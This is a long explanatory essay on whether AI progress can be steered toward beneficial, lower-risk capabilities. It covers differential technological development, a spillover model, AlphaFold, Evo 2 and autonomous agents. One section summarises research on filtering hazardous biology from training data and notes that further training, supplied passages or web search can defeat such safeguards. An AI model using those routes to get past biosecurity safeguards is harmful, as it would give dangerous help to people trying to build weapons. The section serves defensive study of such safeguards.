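# Should AI progress be steered toward beneficial, lower-risk capabilities?

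## The argument, its premises and a way to test them

AI capabilities differ in how much harm they can do. A program that predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence helps biologists look for medicines, and it would be hard to hurt anyone with it directly. But anyone who gets a copy of a program that breaks into computer networks without human direction can do damage with it the same day. If nobody can stop AI progress as a whole, should the people who fund and conduct the research favour advances like the protein program over advances like the network-breaking one?

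Those who answer yes usually appeal to differential technological development, the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, mostly with examples from nanotechnology and biology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the impulse back to the Mohists, thinkers in China's Warring States period who taught threatened cities how to withstand attack, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. Critics doubt that the strategy carries over to AI. Some think that nearly any gain in capability contributes to general progress, which would leave no safe direction to favour. Others think that nobody can choose the order in which technologies are invented.

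### Why steer rather than ban

Bostrom's case starts from the claim, made in *Existential Risks* (2002), that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans are hard to enforce because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories leaves little for inspectors to find. How much a violation matters depends on the technology. A few firms that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage, so an imperfectly enforced ban on those chemicals may be good enough. But if the ban covers microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation could wipe out humanity.

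He went on to say that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down the dangerous technologies and speeding up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology it meant deploying defences before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities, because a secret is very hard to contain when many people share it.

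Bans have a somewhat better record than this reasoning suggests. Sandberg reviewed many historical attempts. A 1995 protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. American controls on the export of strong encryption failed in the same decade, largely because code spreads so easily. Sandberg thinks bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can do the work cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, and when the incentives are strong. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. AI seems to meet some of the conditions for both success and failure, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres, but anyone with access to the trained model can copy the file.

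The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed partial bans too quickly. People fit door locks even though a determined burglar can get past them. Nielsen also argues that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that, in practice, nobody developed them. If he is right, bans should be part of the strategy, since even a ban that people gradually get around changes which technologies arrive first.

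The pessimism about bans reflects a more general thesis, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, even a capability that nobody prioritises will arrive, either by an indirect route or because general advances have made the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. Bostrom accepted that the conjecture could be false, because some possible capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never get round to developing one that they could have had.

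The conjecture concerns which capabilities humanity ends up with and leaves open when it gets them, so steering would have to work by changing the timing. Scientists often protest that cutting a field's funding is futile because somebody elsewhere will do the same research. Bostrom answered them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the forum summary *Differential technological development* reproduces. He argued that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can affect all of these. He also noted that researchers hardly ever raise this objection to an increase in their own budgets, although it would apply equally well.

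He did see one way to defend the double standard. If a technology gave a small benefit to its inventors and their country but imposed a larger total harm on everybody, a mostly altruistic developer might still go ahead, reasoning that the harm will come regardless and that somebody may as well collect the benefit. But each developer who reasons this way helps make that forecast true, because it is partly a forecast about what others making the same forecast will do. It also deserves some suspicion when it comes from someone who profits by it.

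### The four premises

The argument for steering AI progress needs four things to be true.

1. Some AI progress will happen anyway, whatever any particular government, company or funder decides.
2. Directions of progress differ in direct risk, meaning the danger an advance carries through its own use, misuse or malfunction.
3. Somebody is able to change the order in which advances arrive.
4. Spillover into dangerous capabilities is small enough, where spillover is the extent to which work on one capability speeds up others.

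The least disputed of these premises is that some AI progress will happen anyway, and the argument needs only this weak version. If both the order in which capabilities arrive and where AI ends up were already fixed, as some critics hold, steering would be impossible.

Differences in direct risk are easy to accept at the extremes but hard to judge in between. Sandberg recalls some failures of foresight. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar in the Soviet Union. Soviet censors saw no military reason to keep his results secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, as with experiments that make pathogens more transmissible, or when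 the technology improves in small steps. He expects prediction to be least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed. General-purpose AI models, usually large language models that perform many kinds of task, therefore look like one of his hard cases, while narrow systems built for one kind of task look like one of the easier ones.

The claim that somebody can change the order has decent historical support. Solar power is the best example. Public and private backers kept supporting it while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a module fell by about 20% with every doubling of total shipments. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them poor guides because each took up a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

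Speeding up is also easier to organise than slowing down. One funder can start work on a protective technology even if every other funder misjudges its value, whereas a delay lasts only as long as everyone able to develop the technology holds back. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the problem that the coordination needed to delay all the risky technologies together may be out of reach. The research group Convergence Analysis adds that people generally like funding and access to knowledge, so taking these away may provoke far more resistance than adding something new. A delay can also leave an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that somebody makes quickly once investment arrives. Acceleration is therefore the more practical half of the strategy, although it is also the half that spillover can undo.

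Bostrom gave a good example of how that could happen. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running it as software, and the resulting mind might keep that person's beliefs and desires. But funding this research could lead to neuromorphic AI first, which borrows the brain's principles loosely without copying a particular person. The research would probably reveal enough about how brains work for somebody to build neuromorphic AI well before anyone could copy a brain faithfully. Daniel Eth, who compared three routes to human-level AI while at Yale University, reports that Bostrom considered the neuromorphic route the least safe of them.

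### Near-term benefit and low risk

Benefit and risk are separate properties, though arguments for steering tend to speak of "beneficial, low-risk" advances as if the two went together. Near-term benefit is the good an advance does within a few years of its arrival, and an advance can have much or little of it at any level of risk. The protein program has high benefit and low direct risk. A model that finds flaws in widely used software has high benefit, because maintainers can repair what it finds, and high direct risk, because attackers can exploit it. An AI system tuned to make viruses more transmissible would carry great risk and offer little benefit that couldn't be obtained more safely. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer carries almost no risk of its own, and it will do little visible good until a quantum computer can break today's encryption. It may still be among the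 best investments of these four, which is a reason not to treat near-term benefit as the whole of an advance's value.

Convergence Analysis makes the related point that whether a decision is good depends on more than its effect on risk. Giving out bednets against malaria saves children's lives, probably without changing the risk of a global catastrophe much either way. Slowing down a technology that is very slightly risky and enormously useful would reduce risk, but it could easily be a bad choice.

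How much near-term benefits count depends on how far ahead one looks. In a thought experiment quoted in the same forum summary, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People alive during the next hundred years would be far better off. After that, roughly the same history would unfold a century early, and if material progress eventually levels off, distant descendants would end up in about the same place. On this view, faster progress brings a limited gain, while the order of inventions can determine whether those descendants exist. Sandberg gives a historical example of order mattering. Vaccines did not have to come after long-range sea voyages, and he believes the reverse order would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

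Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will weigh all this differently, and that can be reasonable, because a medicine that arrives five years early is worth a great deal to patients who would have died waiting for it.

Speed still matters somewhat, even on the long view. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses economic models in which societies put more of their resources into safety as they grow richer. In these models, faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but it can also shorten the dangerous period because people become rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner. If so, a general speed-up could lower total risk. This is a serious objection to treating delay as obviously good. It is a weaker argument about particular AI capabilities, because the models describe the growth of whole economies and the question here is which of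 two inventions comes first.

### What makes a capability protective

The strongest candidates for acceleration are technologies that reduce the danger of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) sorts these into three types.

Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. In the 1960s, American nuclear weapons began to carry permissive action links, locks that make unauthorised use harder. Methods for giving an AI system goals that are safe for people would belong to the same type. Defensive technologies reduce the danger from a risky technology without changing it. Examples are a vaccine against an engineered virus and an AI system that repairs software flaws before an attacker finds them. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal plant. An AI agent pursues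 a goal over many steps and acts through tools with little human direction. A narrow system that only reads medical scans might substitute for an agent with free access to a hospital's network.

In their summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues attach two conditions: people must be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the strategy and keeps the three types.

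Nielsen objects that well-informed people cannot agree on which technologies belong on the protective list. He gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" programme, a shield against long-range missiles. Although a shield sounds purely defensive, many analysts argued that it would upset the balance of mutual deterrence. They thought a United States that no longer feared retaliation would be more able, and more likely, to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in anticipation. Nielsen has also heard some people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with machines, and others call them obviously offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence people's minds.

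Nielsen's most telling example is Bostrom's original paper, which lists superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that getting it early would help against other threats, particularly nanotechnology. It would shorten the time between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen replies that this holds only if superintelligence helps defenders more than attackers. The paper also recommends surveillance, which Nielsen expects to raise risk by default. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that dictators could misuse surveillance, but judged it worth promoting on balance. Nielsen suspects that people's views on which technologies are protective depend on the danger they are discussing,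 which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Still, he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence for protection, and he finds the prospect unsettling.

This seriously weakens any fixed list of good and bad technologies, but it weakens the underlying idea less. Nielsen accepts that some present-day cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft safety engineering, and he proposes that independent people regularly re-evaluate the doubtful ones. The missile shield was defensive, but its effect on the danger of war depended on who owned it and what the other side expected. So we should classify a capability according to who holds it, what threat it is meant to counter, and when. Sandberg is more optimistic than Nielsen. He thinks people often disagree about whether a technology is good overall, but less often about what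 makes things safer. The missile shield counts against this view, because people disagreed about whether it made things safer.

Even correct classification would not guarantee enough protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a scenario where governments regulate AI lightly and rely on defensive technology to contain the results. The paper is pessimistic about this approach because the defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and one gap would be enough for a catastrophe. It accepts that faster defensive work could remove some of the risks.

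### How much spillover is too much

A small model makes the last premise more precise. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a project brings a protective capability forward by *a* days and, through spillover, a dangerous capability forward by *s* × *a* days. If *s* is 30% and the protection arrives 100 days sooner, the danger arrives 30 days sooner. The protection gains 70 days relative to the danger, but everyone has 30 fewer days to prepare for the danger in other ways, such as passing laws or studying the problem.

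Let *g* be the worth of one extra day of lead for the protection, and let *t* be the cost of having one day less before the danger. The gain is *g* × (*a* − *s* × *a*) and the loss is *t* × *s* × *a*. Setting the gain above the loss and dividing by *a* gives the condition under which the project helps:

*s* < *g* / (*g* + *t*)

If losing a day does as much harm as gaining a day of lead does good, spillover has to stay below 50%. If it does three times as much harm, spillover has to stay below 25%. The project with 30% spillover has a net gain of 40 units (70 − 30) in the first case and a net loss of 20 (70 − 90) in the second. People who agree on every technical fact about the project could therefore still disagree about whether to fund it, because they value the time before the danger differently.

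That value is hard to estimate and may change over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that another year before advanced AI could lower total risk, because alignment research would continue. But the returns to that research probably diminish, and other dangerous technologies could arrive during the wait, so a delay of centuries would be unwise. In the model, *t* is positive at first and may eventually turn negative. Bostrom's 2002 view implies that *t* was already negative for superintelligence.

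The value of a day's lead varies just as much. Lead time for a defence that does not work, or that nobody deploys, is worth nothing, so *g* is zero and so is the permitted spillover. The pessimism of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* matters here, because protection that will never be good enough cannot justify a project's spillover.

An advance with no protective value is justified only if its near-term benefit is greater than *t* × *s* × *a*, where *a* is now the number of days by which the project brings its own capability forward. If other people are building a defence against the danger and their schedule does not change, the advance also shortens their lead, and the threshold rises to (*g* + *t*) × *s* × *a*. A specialised scientific tool easily meets either threshold if nobody learns from it how to build anything else. A broad improvement in general-purpose models might meet neither,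 however useful its customers find it.

Spillover can also be negative, because people and computers that work on one thing are not working on another. If a protective project hires researchers who would otherwise have built the dangerous capability, their absence may delay that capability by more than the project's published findings speed it up. The project then brings the defence sooner without bringing the danger sooner, so there is no trade-off. But an attractive safe project can also speed up the danger by training newcomers who later take their skills to riskier work.

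Days in the model are measured against what would have happened without the project. If another laboratory was about to release the same tool next week, *a* is seven at most, and the project can do little good or harm by changing the timing. This limits both the credit a developer can claim for a benefit that was coming anyway and the blame a critic can place on one laboratory for a danger that several others were about to create.

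Nobody has direct measurements of *s*, *g* or *t* for a real AI capability. Rough judgements are possible all the same, and they come down to four questions about any given advance:

1. What is its near-term benefit, and who gets it?
2. What direct risk does it carry through its own use, misuse or malfunction?
3. How large is its spillover, above all into capabilities that are more dangerous than itself?
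4. What is its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it?

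## AlphaFold and other scientific models

The argument for steering looks strongest for AI systems that answer a single kind of scientific question. The best known is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built to predict the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

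### From a string of letters to a shape

A cell builds a protein as a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which then folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from an organism's genes fairly easily, but finding the shape used to be slow. In a 2026 interview with Hassabis, transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, the journalist Cleo Abram said that finding a single protein's shape used to take years of effort and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

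AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the order of its amino acids. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) puts the number of ways an average protein could fold at roughly 10^300, so checking them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind trained a neural network on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over the previous thirty or forty years. The network learned constraints on how chains fold, which lets it search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It can produce a plausible structure for an unfamiliar protein in a few seconds.

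Hassabis says AlphaFold 2, the version that solved the problem in 2020, has "atomic" accuracy, meaning its predictions are precise enough to be useful to experimental biologists. He also calls its solutions approximate. AlphaFold 2 predicted a still picture of one protein, but proteins in a living cell move and interact. AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, predicts how a protein fits together with one other molecule, such as a piece of DNA or a possible drug. Neither version can model the long chains of interactions in a whole cell.

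Training AlphaFold to reproduce known protein structures did not teach it planning, persuasion or programming. It has no way to represent a conversation or a computer program, and it doesn't act on its predictions. Its design is also hard to reuse. Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, that the protein problem needed its own "bespoke architecture". Someone who stole a copy of AlphaFold would still have to do nearly all the work of building an agent.

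Narrowness doesn't always keep spillover this low. DeepMind also built AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, the calculation that neural networks perform most. Hassabis told Abram that making this calculation just 5% faster would save a great deal of the money companies spend on training. DeepMind's AlphaChip helps engineers lay out the chips that train Google's models. Both systems are about as specialised as AlphaFold, but they can make all AI development cheaper. AlphaFold's spillover is small both because it is narrow and because its subject is proteins.

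With so little spillover, AlphaFold needs only a modest near-term benefit to be worthwhile, provided that its direct risk is also low.

### Structures predicted and patients helped

Scientists who built earlier prediction programs usually set up a server, where biologists submitted a sequence and waited, sometimes for days, for a structure. DeepMind planned to do the same until Hassabis calculated during a meeting in 2021 that AlphaFold was fast enough to predict the structure of every known protein within a year. The company did so and put the results in a free database, which now holds more than 200 million structures. The European Bioinformatics Institute adds newly discovered proteins every year.

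More than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, according to *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hassabis thinks the free database has been especially useful to people who study crops, or diseases that mostly affect poor countries, such as malaria and Chagas disease, because these researchers often cannot afford to determine protein structures by experiment. AlphaFold has also helped with basic biology: within about a year of the release, several teams combined its predictions with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, through which material enters and leaves a cell's nucleus.

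The medical benefits are much harder to find. Abram told Hassabis that she had struggled to identify a drug people could take today that AlphaFold had helped develop. He replied that, as he understood it, some drugs were now in clinical trials, and he hoped that in a few years there would be dozens developed partly with AlphaFold. He then gave his favourite example, the nuclear pore complex, which he described as more a matter of fundamental biology.

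Drug developers need to know more than a protein's structure. Chemists have to work out which part of the protein a drug should attach to, design a compound that attaches there firmly, and check whether it also attaches to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. The drug then has to be tested in people. Isomorphic Labs, a company that Hassabis founded in 2021 to develop medicines using AlphaFold, is trying to predict more of these steps by computer. It claims that its newer system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest combinations of proteins and possible drugs. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the result.

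The company's schedule has slipped. In January 2025 Hassabis told Albergotti that he hoped to have a first AI-designed drug in clinical trials by the end of that year. By February 2026 the hoped-for date had moved to the end of 2026, Lichtenberg reported. On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive results from preclinical research, the stage before a drug is tested in people, but it had not yet begun clinical trials.

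Other companies are further ahead, though it is often unclear how much AI contributed to their drugs. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The tracker also gives the agency's typical success rates for each phase of testing, which, multiplied together, imply that about one in sixteen drugs that enter trials gets through all three phases.

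AlphaFold has greatly benefited researchers in the near term, but no one has shown more than a small benefit to patients. This delay is fairly normal for medicine, since Hassabis puts the average time to develop a drug at ten years. But it weakens the claim that scientific AI helps the public soon, and the number of predicted structures is poor evidence of how many people are healthier.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

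AlphaFold's direct risk is low for much the same reason that its medical benefits are slow to arrive. Turning a predicted structure into a medicine or a weapon takes much more work. Models that generate new biological sequences may leave less of that work to do.

Evo 2 is a model of genomes. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is likely to matter and generate DNA resembling bacterial genomes or parts of yeast chromosomes. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which 16 AI-designed sequences, about 5.6% of those tested, replicated and suppressed the target bacteria without harming unrelated strains. Doctors might one day treat infections this way,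 but the same general skill would be dangerous if someone used it on viruses that infect people.

Evo 2's developers tried to prevent this by excluding from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. NVIDIA, which helped to develop the model, lists the same exclusion for Evo 2's predecessor. On some tasks involving the missing viruses, Evo 2 does no better than chance, according to ScienceBlog. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that when researchers asked the model to generate the viruses' genomes, it produced only random DNA. The exclusion presumably hinders legitimate science too, since a model trained without these genomes is little help to people developing vaccines against the viruses.

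These tests measured the model as released. But Evo 2 is fully open, as The Microbiologist notes, so anyone can download it and train it further on any data they choose. A good result on the released version doesn't show how much of the missing ability further training would restore.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this kind of durability, though in language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on the same collection with documents likely to contain hazardous biology removed. They used the same amount of training text for every model.

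The filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small language model could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the collection. For most of the training, the researchers skipped this review and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. They used the review in one version of a shorter final stage of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

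The researchers tested the models with questions about harmless biology that is closely related to dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed many questions that a model could answer by guesswork. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they also scored lower than the unfiltered model, but they did worse than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

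Filtering caused no observed decline in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. This is encouraging, but filtering is most likely to harm abilities closely related to the deleted text, which are often the ones a biologist wants. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so many documents could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

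More surprisingly, the effect of filtering largely lasted through further training. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text over 10,000 steps, but the models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to make circuit breaking quickly stop working, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

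The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much protection in practice, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get. The relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. They leave open how much of this material an attacker would need.

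Filtering also has a weakness unrelated to further training. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can look up the passage could read it without the model. That is true of the questions in this test, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, but it is less reassuring when the person needs help understanding what they have found.

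The models were small and uncompetitive, and multiple-choice questions are a limited way to measure danger. Still, the experiment supports a moderately optimistic view of direct risk in scientific AI. Developers can remove much hazardous knowledge using few resources, and removing it before training seems to last longer than suppressing it afterwards. The method looks best suited to specific facts that appear in relatively few documents. Other studies have found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from behaving badly, perhaps because bad behaviour requires no specialist knowledge.

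### Science moves to general-purpose models

The biggest problem for the favourable case is that narrow systems can do only some of the work of science. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says he looks for three features when deciding whether a problem suits DeepMind's methods: an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data (or a good enough simulation) to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three, but choosing which hypothesis to investigate and deciding what a confusing experiment means both lack a clear measure of success. If AI is to help with these tasks, general-purpose models are the most likely candidates.

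Even Isomorphic Labs, the company that grew out of AlphaFold, now combines its specialised simulation models with agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". In January 2025 Hassabis still expected difficult scientific problems to need specialised systems "for a little while", but thought a single general model would eventually handle both robotics and drug discovery.

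Gains in mathematics can spill over into a general-purpose model's other abilities. In 2025 Deep Think, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students. Proving theorems seems about as harmless as predicting protein shapes, but Google also uses the Gemini family for assistants and for agents that operate a web browser. Hassabis told Albergotti that adding mathematics or coding to a model's training sometimes "actually helps your general reasoning capabilities". Improving AlphaFold, by contrast, doesn't make an assistant better at reasoning.

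This evidence shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Hassabis described his company's experience without giving measurements, and he added that specialised training can also make a model worse at other things. The medal doesn't show how much of Deep Think's skill would carry over to a task such as planning. But spillover from scientific progress is probably far higher in a general-purpose model than in AlphaFold. In the extreme case, where every advance in the general-purpose model's scientific ability came from better general reasoning, spillover would be close to 100%. The benefit would then have to outweigh nearly the full harm of bringing dangerous capabilities forward by the same number of days.

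Direct risk also rises, because a scientific assistant built on a general-purpose model has all of that model's other abilities, including any cyber ability that came with its coding skill. O'Brien and colleagues describe several warnings about biological risks that developers gave for general-purpose AI products in 2025. Google wrote that a coming revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might be able to give novices seriously harmful help. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to produce weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent.

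Filtering training data, the safeguard that works best for a narrow model, is also less effective for a general-purpose agent. Evo 2 can't search the web for the genomes missing from its training data, but an agent with a search tool can look up what its developers removed. The agent is then in the same position as the filtered language models that were given the answer in a passage.

Developers could keep some of the advantages of narrow systems by having a general-purpose model call on specialised tools instead of learning everything itself. A better protein simulator would then improve the results without improving the model's reasoning, and the developer could keep sensitive tools and data away from most users. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that companies that don't release their models' weights, the files needed to run a model independently, could train a model without hazardous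 knowledge and give trusted users access to that knowledge through a separate database. This would reduce the danger from sensitive knowledge, but the model would still need enough general ability to use its tools well, and improving that ability spills over into other capabilities as much as any other general advance does.

### The path Hassabis would have preferred

In 2025 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". When Abram read the remark back to him in their interview, he gave a fuller account, which appears in the Versolexis transcript. He said that, ideally, the best scientists would have worked together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to develop artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human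 mental abilities). They would have tried to understand each step before taking the next, even if that took ten or twenty years longer. Meanwhile, narrow systems could have given people new medicines, materials and sources of energy.

This is close to the argument for steering, except that Hassabis wanted the narrow systems to use algorithms that researchers were developing on the way to general intelligence. AlphaFold came after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and he says that victory convinced him the methods were ready for science. His plan would have made general AI research slower and more careful, but it still depended on that research continuing.

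Hassabis gives several reasons why things turned out differently. Language proved much easier for AI than he and other researchers had expected. They thought it might need several more breakthroughs, but the transformer, a neural network design invented by Google researchers, was enough when combined with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and its popularity surprised even OpenAI. A "ferocious" commercial race followed, along with rivalry between the United States and China. Lichtenberg reports that Google merged its two main AI research groups under Hassabis in 2023, partly to pool the computing power that models like Gemini need. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes a 2026 event at which Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for regulation that could keep pace.

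Most of these obstacles hindered the delay he wanted much more than they hindered the narrow systems. DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change in a person's DNA is likely to cause disease. The race may have diverted people and computers from such projects, but a single laboratory could still pursue them, whereas a long delay in general AI required all the leading laboratories to agree.

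Hassabis also sees some advantages in what happened. The public can try AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, which gives society time to adjust, and millions of users find faults that internal testing would miss. He is not a neutral source, since he runs one of the competing companies and AlphaFold is his most celebrated achievement. But his preference goes against his employer's commercial interest in moving fast, which makes it somewhat more credible.

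It is difficult to estimate how many years AlphaFold saved. Biologists had been working on protein folding for fifty years, and many groups had built prediction programs, so somebody would probably have solved the problem eventually. It is easier to argue that DeepMind made a difference by predicting structures for nearly all known proteins and giving them away, because the usual practice in the field was to answer requests one by one. The effect was probably largest for researchers who could not afford to determine structures themselves.

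Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion in its three announced funding rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), and the latest round couldn't fit every investor who wanted to join. A few million dollars more from a public funder or charity would probably change very little. Such a funder could do more by paying for narrow models of neglected diseases, where drug companies expect little profit. That would be a good use of money even though it would do almost nothing to slow general-purpose AI development.

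## Autonomous agents or tools that assist people

AlphaFold makes predictions, and biologists decide what to do with them. The leading AI companies increasingly want to build general-purpose agents that plan and carry out most of the work people do. If people can choose the order in which technologies are invented, companies could first improve the tools that assist people and wait to build the most autonomous agents until somebody knows how to control them. But the founders of one company working toward such agents have argued that people can't choose the order.

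### Is the order of invention fixed?

Mechanize is a start-up devoted to automating the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. This claim is much stronger than Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which leaves order and timing open.

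Barnett and colleagues' first argument is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

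These cases do show that individual inventors are easy to replace. If Hall had never taken up chemistry, Héroult would still have found the aluminium smelting process that year. Similarly, a single AI laboratory that declines to build an agent will probably delay agents by months rather than decades. But the cases are weak evidence about the order in which technologies are invented, because each involves people already working on the same problem. They don't show how long it would have taken to discover a better smelting method if nobody had been looking for one. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't.

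If a company makes almost no difference by holding back, then Mechanize also makes almost no difference by hurrying in the hope of medical cures and enormous wealth. The same objection applies to the scientists who told Bostrom that funding cuts were futile.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies converge on the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

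Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs used the wheel in children's toys but not for transport. Some historians say this was because they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago doubts this explanation because people can push a wheelbarrow, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also mentions a simple analogue computer that the Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

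Drago is right that societies don't all develop technology in the same order. The Aztecs, unlike the Spanish, built great cities and an organised state without carts. But his examples are less encouraging about AI than he suggests. The Aztecs had no neighbours with carts, so going without them put nobody at a disadvantage, whereas AI companies watch one another closely and copy what works. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, points out that the Amish have kept their way of life despite the incentives to modernise, but concedes that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society.

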